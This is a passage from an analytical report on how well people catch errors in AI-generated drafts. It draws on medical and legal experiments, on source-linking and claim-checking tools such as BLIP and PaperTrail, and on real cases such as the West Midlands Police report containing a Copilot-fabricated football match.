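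LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports 11 hallucinations in the work students finished using o1-preview and 3 in the work they finished using Vincent. If every student completed every assignment, that is about one for every 23 assignments with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent. These counts are so small that, if both tools left hallucinations at the same rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

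Nobody planted these errors, so the trial can't show what share of them the students caught. The students who used o1-preview might have received 12 fabrications and caught one, or received 100 and caught 89. Vincent's lower count might mean that it produced fewer fabrications, that its links to sources made checking easier, or both. The two tools also ran on different models, so the trial can't isolate the effect of source access.

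Unlike many audits, the trial included a group without AI. The earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported that students using Vincent produced roughly as many hallucinations as students using no AI, so people evidently put unsupported material into legal work on their own too.

Both tools raised the overall quality of the work in four of the six assignments, mainly by making it clearer, better organised and more professional. Their effect on accuracy was mixed, except in an assignment where students analysed a single document they had been given, in which o1-preview improved accuracy. Summarising one interview is a similar task, so this result is mildly encouraging for witness statements, though less so for a fraud file. Because clarity improved more reliably than accuracy, a supervisor who judges a draft by how well it reads will tend to overrate it. OpenAI and Vincent's owner, vLex,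 gave the students free access to the tools but did not fund the trial, according to Schwarcz and colleagues.

### What changed detection, and what stayed fixed

The studies differ in so many ways at once that their percentages can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Error | Reviewers | How often wrong | Time pressure | Material to check against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | Wrong facts, harmful omissions | 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | Not varied | The patient's message | 67% of faulty drafts missed |
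| Diagnostic advice | Wrong recommendations | 44 physicians trained in AI | 3 of 6 cases in one group | 75 minutes for six cases | Case description, usual references | Score 14 points lower |
| Mammogram ratings | Wrong suggested rating | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 images | Not varied | The image | 20% to 46% rated correctly, by experience |
| Missed cancers | No prompt where one was due | 10 screening readers | Deliberately high | Not varied | The image | Sensitivity 39%, against 71% unaided |
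| Legal assignments | Fabrications from ordinary use | 127 law students | Unknown | Not varied | Legal sources, or a supplied document | 11 left with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent |

Expertise made the clearest difference. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. Liu and colleagues report that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with incorrect AI output. The same people may also gain the most from the tool. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists, and biased output removed much of the benefit. In the police pilots at Warren and Hertfordshire, weaker writers also gained the most from the drafts. If the medical pattern holds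 for police, these officers most need someone else to check the result.

Warnings helped too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because that group received both warnings together, either could account for most of the gain. Three models that read the same faulty transcript could all approve an invented line, as could two reviewers who rely on the same transcript.

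Studies disagree about whether a model's explanations help people catch its errors. Liu and colleagues report that showing a machine's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong advice more. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with radiology cases, physicians corrected more of a model's errors when it explained the reasoning behind its diagnosis. An explanation probably helps when the reader can test it. Anyone who reads "The witness was sober, because she gave a clear account" can see that the inference is weak. "The driver was about thirty, because the witness described him" sounds like proof, and a reviewer would have to play the recording to find out that it isn't.

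None of the five studies in the table compared frequent errors with rare ones. Their high error rates may make reviewers look better than they would at work, because people miss a larger share of targets in visual search when the targets are rare, and because a physician who has already found two bad drafts may read the third more suspiciously. The studies used high rates to limit how much reviewers had to read. If one draft in a hundred had contained an error, each physician in Biro's study would have had to read about 400 drafts to see four with errors.

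Everyone within each experiment also worked under the same time pressure. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found more automation bias when people had to decide quickly, and found it even in highly experienced practitioners. But we can't tell from those reviews how many extra errors a supervisor with twelve statements and two hours would miss.

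No experiment gave two groups the same draft but only one of them the source record. This is the most serious gap for investigations, because an officer with the recording can check the draft against it and a supervisor with only the text can't. The closest evidence is a finding, cited by Liu and colleagues, that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify independently. This suggests that easier access to the source record would help, but the size of the effect is unknown.

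Each experiment was also short, and a single afternoon is not long enough to detect a loss of skill that develops over months. Sánchez describes a possible example of such a loss among 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who searched the bowel for growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before AI entered routine use, and in 22.4% during the three months after. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall. If AI caused it, supervisors who stopped writing or reading full statements might also lose some of their skill.

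### From clinics to investigations

The reviewers in these studies were doctors and law students, not detectives or intelligence analysts, so the general pattern is the finding most likely to apply to investigative work. Qualified people with a professional duty to be right accepted wrong output from a machine, and they looked less carefully where it had flagged nothing. The pattern does not depend on medicine, since it appeared in a flight task as well as with images, written cases and drafted messages. A police force would need a good reason to assume that its own supervisors are exempt.

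The percentages don't carry over to officers. Officers could be more careful than the physicians, because an officer who signs a false statement may have to defend it under cross-examination, while missing an error in a simulation harms nobody. On the other hand, the physicians had volunteered for a study and probably knew that somebody was watching, which may have made them more careful than a tired officer at two in the morning.

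The task also differs. Sánchez suggests that language-model advice helps physicians so little because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Many claims in a police draft are easier to check. For example, an officer can find out whether the witness saw a driver by listening to two minutes of the recording. If officers open the recording, they may detect fabrications and distortions far more reliably than physicians detect wrong diagnoses. Checking an unsupported inference is more like checking a diagnosis. To judge whether the thieves used Gary's keys, an officer has to weigh the evidence again after reading a draft that confidently states a conclusion.

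Expertise will probably help investigators in fewer situations than it helped the radiologists. A very experienced radiologist can see in the image that the suggested rating is wrong. An experienced detective knows that a statement about a burglary should include how the thieves got in, and may be suspicious when it doesn't. But without the source record, a senior reviewer has little advantage over a new one in checking the particular facts of a case, such as whether a van was white or blue, and may be more confident.

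Researchers could use the warehouse interview for a direct test. They would give officers a draft with one error of each kind: the invented driver, the wrong owner of the keys, the missing wine and the conclusion about how the thieves got in. Some officers would instead receive a draft with no errors, so that the researchers could count false alarms. Half would get the recording and half only the transcript, and software would log what each officer opened. If 30 officers reviewed the faulty draft, there would be 30 chances to catch each kind of error. That is enough to distinguish a detection rate of 30% from 80%, but not from 45%.

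## Experiments with source links, highlights and automated checkers

A reviewer who has the source record still has to find the relevant part of it. In California, journalists, lawyers and university researchers are building the first statewide database of police use of force, from more than 3,500 cases that fill over 1.5 million pages. A language model extracts facts such as the names of the officers who used force. To confirm one name, the journalists often read an entire document, dozens of pages long. An engineer on the project wrote a search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain". The search cut review time to about a seventh, but it returned some irrelevant passages and missed some relevant ones.

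*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes work in this area and a tool called BLIP, which takes the reader to the few sentences an answer is based on. Other tools highlight matching words or have a second model check each claim. Most experiments with such tools measured how fast people worked or how much they liked the result, and only a few counted the errors people caught.

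### Finding the passage behind an answer

The easiest way to make a source link is to ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues tested this on 2,500 questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, contracts and medical research. They gave each model only the sentences it had cited and asked the question again. GPT-4o gave the same answer 74% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 65% and Gemini 2 Flash 53%.

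All three models are old, and newer ones may do better. A link that fails the test may also still be useful to a person. Someone reading Amazon's annual report knows who "we" are in "we employed 29,239 people", but a model given only that sentence cannot identify the company.

BLIP keeps searching until it has a passage that passes the test:

1. The model answers the question from the full text.
2. The software cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and the answer.
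3. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the model repeats its original answer. If this takes too many blocks, the software switches to a faster search that repeatedly halves the range.
4. It tries deleting sentences from the remaining text, one or several at a time, and asks the question again after each deletion. A deletion stands if the answer stays the same. The software stops when removing any one sentence would change the answer.

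For the question "Who lent out his keys?", BLIP would probably reduce the warehouse interview to "Gary told me next day he'd lent his keys to somebody." In the tests, the final passages made up 3% to 11% of the text, and finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP guarantees only that every sentence it returns is necessary to that passage, so a shorter passage may exist elsewhere in the text.

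BLIP's passages always reproduce the model's answer because of how the search works, so the match is not evidence that the answer is right.

### Why a passage can reproduce a wrong answer

BLIP runs the same question through the same model, so if the model makes a mistake consistently, BLIP will find a passage that seems to support it. Suppose the warehouse employee first says that the van was white, then ten minutes later corrects this to grey. If the model's answer is "white", BLIP will return her first statement and leave out the correction, because the model can produce the same answer without it. The reviewer then sees a genuine quotation supporting a wrong claim and has little reason to keep reading.

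A passage can also give the right answer by coincidence. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about when a scientific paper came out, where one of the passages that produce the correct year is a reference to a different paper. BLIP can return several separate passages so that a person can reject such a match. Returning five passages raises the cost to about 1.8 times that of the original question.

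For some questions, no short passage is useful for checking the answer. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and a model given only the number 3 will return the same average. Similarly, if an officer asks whether anybody mentioned a weapon, a model given almost any single sentence from the file could answer "no".

How much a source passage helps depends on the kind of error. A reviewer who sees "he'd lent his keys" beside "The witness had lent her keys" can spot the distortion at once. If the model invented the driver, BLIP can't return a sentence that describes him, and an irrelevant passage would give readers reason to doubt the claim. An unsupported inference is harder to notice. One passage from a police report listed a man as both "involved officer" and "reporting officer", and readers couldn't tell whether he had used force. Supporting passages don't help with omissions, because the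 draft has no claim about the missing fact to link from.

Eight people tried BLIP on four documents, including a police report. They rated its passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary retrieval system. The gap was smaller for the police report (4.1 against 3.1). When participants had no passages, or poor ones, they often resorted to keyword searches and skimmed about 18 matches to find the evidence, so BLIP probably saves time.

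These ratings are weak evidence about whether reviewers catch errors. Readers scored how well a passage supported the model's answer, so a passage that convincingly supported a wrong answer could score highly. Lin and colleagues don't report how often readers recognised a wrong answer. They estimate that BLIP reduces the reviewer's reading to 3% to 12% of the document, but they based this on the length of the passages and assumed that the reviewer would read nothing else. A reviewer who worked that way would never reach the employee's correction about the van.

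### Finding evidence in sixty documents

In a summary of a whole case file, the evidence for one sentence may come from several documents. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits each sentence into claims and searches the documents for evidence. A model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. In one example, a summary correctly said that Hurricane Harvey had strengthened over unusually warm water, but wrongly said that it came ashore as a Category 5 storm. The tool marked the first claim as supported and the second as contradicted, with a link to an article that said the storm was Category 4.

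Xu and colleagues tested whether the way documents were arranged on screen affected how well people checked a summary. Eighteen people each worked with three sets of 60 news articles and answered ten questions about each set. They saw one set as an ordinary list, one with similar articles close together, and one with articles arranged by how relevant they were to the summary and which part of it they related to.

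| Average result | Ordinary list | Similar articles together | Arranged by summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Minutes taken | 12.25 | 10.68 | 8.24 |
| Confidence out of 7 | 5.64 | 6.24 | 6.31 |

More than half of the improvement in correct answers came from two questions, which asked what topics the articles covered and how many discussed a particular topic. Layout made no significant difference to whether people found an unsupported claim. When similar articles were grouped together, three more of the 18 people found a contradicted claim than with the list (p = 0.046). But the three layouts did not differ significantly overall on that question, and Xu and colleagues made so many comparisons that a few p-values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance.

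For another question, people had to choose the documents that the label on a summary sentence was based on. Arranging the articles by the summary made them more confident in their choices but no more accurate. In a police force, this could do harm, because a confident supervisor has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

One likely reason for the weak results on contradicted and unsupported claims is that all three layouts showed the model's labels. People could find a contradicted claim by looking for its label, wherever the articles were. The experiment therefore can't show how well people find contradictions the software missed, and Xu and colleagues don't report how people did when a label was wrong.

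The gain in finding relevant documents still matters for investigations, because a reviewer can't compare a claim with a message they never find. But a fraud file may contain millions of documents, and nobody knows whether a layout that works for 60 documents would help with that many.

### What people do with the evidence

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested PaperTrail, a tool that splits both the model's answer and its source papers into claims. It shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, both written by Google's Gemini, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary source links for the other.

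The researchers trusted the model less after using PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, against 4.22 with ordinary links), but they didn't edit more. They left about 75% of the wording unchanged with PaperTrail and 73% with ordinary links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

Time was one obstacle. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft, the system responded slowly, and over half of the participants mentioned the time limit. One wrote that the limit made them rely on the AI more and check less. The supervisors who rated AI-assisted police reports as less accurate, yet approved them at the same rate, may also have lacked a quick way to settle their doubts.

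However, as with the doctors' edits to drafted replies, the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors people caught. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't count the errors left in the finished texts, so PaperTrail might have helped people fix more mistakes with the same number of changes.

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) measured whether people recognised wrong answers. They had language models highlight the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them, so that each fact had the same colour in both places. They selected 60 right and 60 wrong answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, and made a second copy of each without the highlights. Each of 63 students saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had two minutes to judge each one.

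| Average result | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model was right | 79% | 84% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 72% | 55% |
| Time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

With highlights, students worked faster and accepted more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. This made them more accurate when the model was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Judging by the published spread of individual scores, and assuming the groups were about the same size, chance could easily produce the gain but would rarely produce a loss that large.

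Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights could still raise a reviewer's overall accuracy. If students with these rates judged 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, highlights would raise their overall accuracy from about 78% to 83%. They would wrongly reject about 147 correct answers instead of 201, but they would accept 23 wrong answers instead of 14. Overall accuracy gives both mistakes the same weight, but a reviewer of police statements might accept the extra false alarms that come with working without highlights in order to miss fewer errors, because a false alarm takes a few minutes and a missed error could affect a charge.

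The colours show only that two phrases match. If "Gary" and "keys" each have the same colour in the transcript as in the sentence "The thieves let themselves in with Gary's keys", the sentence looks well sourced, even though nobody told the police how the thieves got in. The students' task was still easier than a supervisor's in one respect, because everything they needed was in a short question rather than spread over an hour of audio.

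A 2021 study of legal summaries by Norkute and colleagues found that highlighting the source text increased lawyers' trust and reduced their editing time (cited in Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026, *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*). These effects may not mean better review, since the students in the study by Nguyen and colleagues also worked faster and accepted more, but missed more errors.

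### Sources, explanations and confidence marks

Sources that reviewers can check seem to help them more than the model's account of its own reasoning. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations generally made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could verify made them less likely to rely on wrong answers and helped them rely on right ones.

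In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, people checked facts in AI output with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence it had found led to more appropriate trust.

This may explain why sources helped in these studies while highlights made the students worse at detecting errors. A source can contradict the claim it accompanies, and a reader who opens it may notice. A highlight, like a green label, is the model's own judgement that the claim and the evidence agree. If this explanation is right, an officer reviewing the warehouse statement would do better to read the witness's words about the van before seeing whether the software marks the claim as supported. No experiment has compared the two orders using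 police statements.

Marking how confident the model is has produced mixed results. In one laboratory study that Martin-Boyle and colleagues review, highlighting confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking individual words as uncertain made people rely less on wrong answers, but often slowed them down and didn't reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on the model. Simple disclaimers that stayed on screen could also be effective. The traffic-light signals in the earlier trial with physicians may also support the use of confidence marks.

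Confidence marks help only if they are lower where the model is wrong. If speech-recognition software adds a line that nobody said, a model summarising the transcript has no evidence that the line is wrong, so it would give that line a high confidence mark.

### Listing what a summary left out

Software that looks for omissions has to start from the source record. Farzi and colleagues built such a prototype for depositions, which are transcripts of testimony that witnesses give under oath before a trial. They used nine transcripts, which average about 3,760 lines.

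A model first extracts a list of facts from the transcript, with the page and line numbers of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the summary, and Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, compares it with the list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. A lawyer can read the missing facts, click through to the testimony and decide which ones to add. The prototype can also place two summaries side by side and show which facts appear in only one.

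The software also checks whether each citation supports its sentence. In one example, the summary gives the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The cited testimony contains the figure but doesn't specify life insurance, so the software marks the citation as insufficient. A hurried reader might well have accepted the citation after finding "$10 million" on the cited page.

With this design, a reviewer of the warehouse statement might see "The witness had drunk a couple of glasses of wine" in a list of missing facts. But a model also writes the list, and if it leaves out the wine too, the reviewer won't be warned and may take a short list as proof that the summary is complete. A list with hundreds of trivial facts could be just as bad, because the reviewer would have to find the wine among them. Farzi and colleagues plan to let users mark facts as vital, which would help.

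They report no test with lawyers or other users, so it is unclear whether the list helps people find omissions. Nextpoint, a legal software company that employs one of the three researchers, supported the work with a gift.

A map of the documents can reveal larger omissions. In another example from Xu and colleagues, a set of 60 articles was half about business and half about science. On the map, the summary's sentences all clustered near the business articles, and 26 science articles had no sentence nearby. A fraud investigator could use such a map to notice that a summary had omitted an entire set of messages between two directors. It would not reveal the omission of a single sentence from an interview, because the interview would still appear near the summary's sentences.

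### When a second model helps and when it repeats the mistake

A second model can be useful as a checker because checking a claim against a passage is often easier than writing the summary. Lin and colleagues tested five models on a related task, deciding whether two short texts meant the same thing. The models agreed with the existing labels on about 94% of 2,000 pairs. GPT-5 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model is not automatically a better checker.

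Even a checker that is right 94% of the time makes many mistakes compared with the number of errors it is looking for. The 40-claim warehouse statement contains two wrong claims on average. Suppose a second model flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones, so it is right about 94% of the time. It would flag 3.5 claims on average, and more than half of them would be correct. As before, the reviewer recognises 80% of the errors in the claims they check.

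| What the reviewer checks | Claims checked | Expected residual errors |
|---|---|---|
| A random quarter of the claims | 10 | 1.6 |
| Only the flagged claims | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Every claim | 40 | 0.4 |

In this example, the checker greatly helps a supervisor who has time to check only a few claims. But if a supervisor who used to check every claim now checks only the flagged ones, the number of errors left rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

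The calculation assumes that the second model can detect the errors. If it relies on the same faulty transcript as the first, it will miss the errors that come from that transcript, as a second human reviewer would, no matter which company built the model. If both wrong claims come from the transcript, a reviewer who follows the flags will check about two correct claims and leave both errors in. To catch them, the checker would need different evidence, such as a second transcript from other speech-recognition software. That transcript might also be wrong, but a disagreement between the two would show the reviewer which part of the recording to play.

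Asking the same model again is a weaker check. One common method has a model answer a question several times and treats disagreement as a sign of invention, because made-up details tend to vary between attempts. This fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Flash five times on a set of questions about the relative positions of objects. With highlighting, it gave the same final answer all five times for 97% of the questions, but at most about 65% of its answers were right, so it must have repeated the same wrong answer for roughly a third of the questions.

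Nguyen and colleagues also compared two automated measures of hallucination in the model's answers to five sets of questions. On the measure based on repeated answers, a set of arithmetic questions scored worst. On the other, in which a newer Gemini model looked for specific errors, the questions about the positions of objects scored worst. The two measures use different scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a police force that used only one measure to decide which drafts most needed a human check could choose the wrong ones.

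Using two models from the same company may carry some of the same risk. In the PaperTrail study, Gemini models wrote the drafts, answered the researchers' questions and extracted the claims from the papers. The deposition prototype uses two Claude models. Neither study measured how often its models made the same mistake, and models from different companies may also make the same mistakes.

A checker can also miss claims entirely. PaperTrail's software has to identify the claims in a text before it can check them, and in tests on two collections it found 88% and 62% of the claims in the reference lists. Martin-Boyle and colleagues consider the 62% figure less reliable because an older language model wrote that reference list. Even at 88%, the software would miss about five of the 40 claims in the warehouse statement, and a reviewer who saw no warnings might assume it had checked them all.

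Splitting sentences into claims can also hide an unsupported inference. "The thieves let themselves in with Gary's keys" might become "Thieves entered the warehouse" and "Gary had lent out his keys". The interview and the missing stock support both claims, but neither includes the unsupported inference that the thieves used the keys. Xu and colleagues show the original sentence next to its claims so that a reader can notice such changes. Their software also has to find evidence before judging a claim, so if its search misses a passage where Gary uses slang, it will report too little evidence for a true claim.

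A second model could decide only the easy cases. In the Google DeepMind study, combining AI and human ratings based on the AI's confidence gave better results than relying on either alone. With police drafts, officers could spend their time on the claims that the checker rates with low confidence. This approach would still let errors in the transcript through.

A checker may also change how people read the claims it doesn't flag. In the earlier experiments, people with an automated aid missed more of the flight events and cancers that the aid had failed to flag than people without it did. A supervisor could easily overlook an invented driver if the checker had put a green label beside the claim. To measure this, researchers could give officers a draft with planted errors and have the software label some of those errors as supported. A second group of officers would review the same draft without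 labels, to show how many of those errors people catch on their own.

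## Real cases: who found the error, and how

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment know where the errors are. In a working police force, somebody has to notice an error first, and outsiders can study it only if it becomes public. But inquiries into real cases can show what experiments can't, such as which checks a force skipped and which record exposed the mistake. The West Midlands case is the best documented, because inspectors, MPs and the police complaints body have all examined it.

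### A football match that never took place

In November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel. On 16 October, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a panel the city council convenes to advise on event safety, had decided that no Maccabi supporters could attend. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, based largely on its account of disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. After heavy public criticism, the panel's chair asked the force to put its information in writing for another meeting on 24 October.

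The force's report stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham on 9 November 2023. There was no such match. Microsoft Copilot had supplied the claim in response to a search. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, listed this among eight inaccuracies in the force's report.

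| In the police report | What Cooke found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match | Fabrication |
| 5,000 officers policed the Ajax match | Dutch police said 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 | Distortion |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Somebody, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal | Distortion |
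| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles | Distortion |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli army | A mixture of several sources, wrongly stated as fact | Unsupported inference |

Another claim was that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, had gone to Amsterdam to study the disorder. He told MPs, in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), that the number came from adding together 50 to 70 fans involved in an altercation with taxi drivers and about 400 fans in a casino, where a hostile crowd was waiting outside to ambush them. If he is right, the report counted the fans in the casino as attackers when they were at risk of being attacked.

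It is unclear how many of these errors came from Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) says that confidential evidence traced some of the key claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query, but the public can't check that evidence. The figure of 5,000 officers seems to have come from a person. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, called it a "professional assumption" by one of his commanders about the total needed over several days. The Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but for a match in Paris. A reviewer who looked only for signs of AI could therefore have removed the West Ham match and left this error in.

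### How the report passed review

The force had staff whose job was to test claims like these. It had appointed an intelligence commander for the match, but Cooke found that this officer took no part in preparing the report and that some of the material had never gone through the force's intelligence unit. The silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it without comparing it with the source records.

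Guildford had also asked the UK Football Policing Unit to review the force's decisions, and he told MPs that the unit supported those decisions. But the unit's review is dated 21 October and the written report 23 October, so the review can't have covered the finished text.

According to Guildford's evidence in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the West Ham error began when an officer searched the national football-policing system for Maccabi's previous UK matches, found nothing, and turned to the internet. Guildford said at the time that the officer had used Google, which turned out to be wrong, but the rest of his account is plausible. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, said that Maccabi had played in the UK but that the system held no record of any incidents. The empty result was therefore useful, because it suggested that the earlier visits had gone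 quietly. The officer instead treated it as a gap to fill, and language models usually produce an answer when asked to fill one.

The invented match also hid an omission. Lord Mann said that Maccabi's last match in England was against Chelsea, with about 3,000 visiting fans, and that London's Metropolitan Police would have a report on it. If the West Midlands commanders had believed in the West Ham match and considered it important, they would have had good reason to phone the same force, and the call would have exposed the error. Guildford told MPs that nobody phoned because the West Ham claim was irrelevant to the assessment. Fabrications often survive this way because people have no reason to check a claim they don't intend to use. The claim stays in the document, where the next reader may rely on it.

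Part of the source record for the Amsterdam claims no longer existed. A chief inspector had spoken to three Dutch commanders online on 1 October. Nobody recorded the meeting, and he threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, which he sent on 9 October. Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said. A reviewer inside the force could only have compared the report with the email or asked the Dutch again. The force did neither well enough to notice that its own figure of 2,000 officers had become 5,000.

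The Safety Advisory Group was the last check. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the group didn't challenge the police enough, although the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The group's members were in roughly the position of the supervisor who has only the text, except that they could have checked the West Ham match in a minute by looking up old football results. They didn't because nobody thought the sentence about it needed checking.

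Cooke attributes much of the problem to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. His list supports this, since seven of the eight errors made the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans look more to blame. The other, the West Ham match, was neutral. Careless mistakes alone would probably have included some that favoured the fans, though Cooke chose which errors to list. He found no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent. The officers' beliefs could also have affected Copilot's answers, as the users' wishes did in Allen and Peterson's tests, but nobody could establish that without the exact wording of the queries.

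### How the West Ham error came out

On 23 November, the Sunday Times, which had a leaked copy of the report, wrote that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. Nick Timothy, a Conservative MP and Aston Villa supporter, published the whole document, according to Jewish News' *MP publishes full West Midlands police Maccabi Tel Aviv report*. On 1 December, Lord Mann read the West Ham passage to MPs and told them that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the day it described.

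He was unusually well qualified to spot the error because he chairs a football supporters' group and had been at the Chelsea match. He could tell the sentence was false without access to police files. The earlier experiments suggest that expertise helps most when the reviewer can see the evidence, but in this case his knowledge of football largely substituted for it.

Guildford accepted the correction immediately, because he had ordered a check of the report before the hearing. He told the MPs that the West Ham claim was "completely wrong" but that the force stood by "the key tenets in the document". Six weeks later, Cooke listed seven more errors. So the force's check had led Guildford to concede only one of the eight errors, even after a national newspaper had questioned the report. The force may have examined some of the other claims and decided to defend them, so one in eight isn't a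 true detection rate. Still, the case suggests that finding one obvious fabrication can leave people too confident about the rest of a report.

It took longer to trace the false match to its source than to discover that it was false. On 1 December, Guildford blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had done an AI search. Timothy then ran the text through five AI-detection tools and said that all five classified it as almost certainly AI-generated. The force told The Jewish Chronicle that somebody had done a simple internet search without AI (*West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*, 2025). On 6 January, Guildford told MPs, "We do not use AI". He corrected this on 12 January in a letter that named Copilot.

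The detection tools pointed to the right explanation, but such tools can be wrong, and five of them may make the same mistake. They also can't identify which product someone used or what they asked it. Stronger evidence came from one of the people Cooke's inspectors interviewed, who told them clearly that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". A record of which tool had supplied each claim would have shown this on the first day. The Home Affairs Committee later found that the use of Copilot had been unauthorised and that staff had not initially told Guildford about it. It therefore concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs, but criticised him for not finding out.

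Cyprus Mail's *UK declares no confidence in police chief behind ban on Israeli fans* (2026) reported that the government had declared it had no confidence in Guildford. By 16 January he had retired. In August 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The IOPC says the investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

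The panel had decided on the original ban eight days before it received the report, so the false match did not cause that decision. AI may still have influenced it, because the Home Affairs Committee says a police letter of 10 October already contained some claims from an AI search. The errors also spread after the ban. An officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its main messages to the media on the same report, so people who never saw the report heard claims from it.

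### Two errors that officers caught in drafts

In the West Midlands, the error was corrected after the force had submitted the report. Two errors by Draft One, Axon's drafting tool, were discovered earlier.

The first case is from Australia in October 2026. Fradella and White cite a report by Australia's ABC News about a test in which officers ran Draft One on a past case. According to the draft, somebody with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against (a woman's) life". The officer who reviewed the draft said that the woman in the body-camera footage had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

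This error is especially dangerous because it reverses the meaning and still makes sense. A threat against a woman's life is plausible alongside a hidden gun, so a supervisor who had only the text would have had no reason to doubt it. In a live case, the sentence could have affected a charge or a bail decision. The officer caught it by comparing the draft with the footage, which is encouraging evidence that the comparison works when someone makes it. But the officer was testing the tool, and so was looking for mistakes. We can't tell from this case whether the same officer would have opened the footage at the end of a night shift, with five other reports to finish.

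In the second case, a draft for the police in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Draft One had picked up audio from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. The officer editing the draft noticed the error before submitting it, according to Sims's article on the technology site TechSpot, *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*.

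Accounts differ on whether this was a real incident. Spider's Web's *Policja testuje dwa systemy AI. Oba przerażają mnie jako obywatela* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, says the recording came from a simulated traffic stop. The article may have combined a demonstration of one tool with a story about another, because it credits Draft One with saving a sergeant six to eight hours a week, while Sims attributes that saving to Code Four, which Heber City was also testing. A Disney film is also more likely to be playing in somebody's home than beside a road. The draft probably came from ordinary police work during the trial, although neither article is strong enough evidence to be sure. Both articles report that somebody corrected the draft, so the frog error did not get past review.

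No reviewer could miss the frog, so it is a poor test of review, but the underlying problem is more serious. Police departments say that Draft One doesn't invent things as ChatGPT does, because its makers have restricted it to the recorded audio. In this case, the tool may have transcribed the film's dialogue correctly, but it treated that dialogue as part of the incident. If the film had been a crime drama in which a character said "He's got a knife", the draft might have reported a knife, and that sentence would have matched the transcript. Only a reviewer who played the recording or remembered the television would have known that the words came from an actor.

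### A judge who compared reports with footage

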